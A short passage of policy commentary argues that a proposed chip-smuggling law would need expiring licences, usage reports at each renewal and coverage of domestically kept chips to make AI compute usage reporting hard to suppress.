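His stated aim is to stop smuggling, and the press accounts don't mention usage reports. A chip that passed one check in a US data centre could run for years without reporting anything. To keep usage reports from being suppressed, the law would also have to make licences expire after a set amount of work, require a usage report for each renewal, and cover chips that never leave the country.
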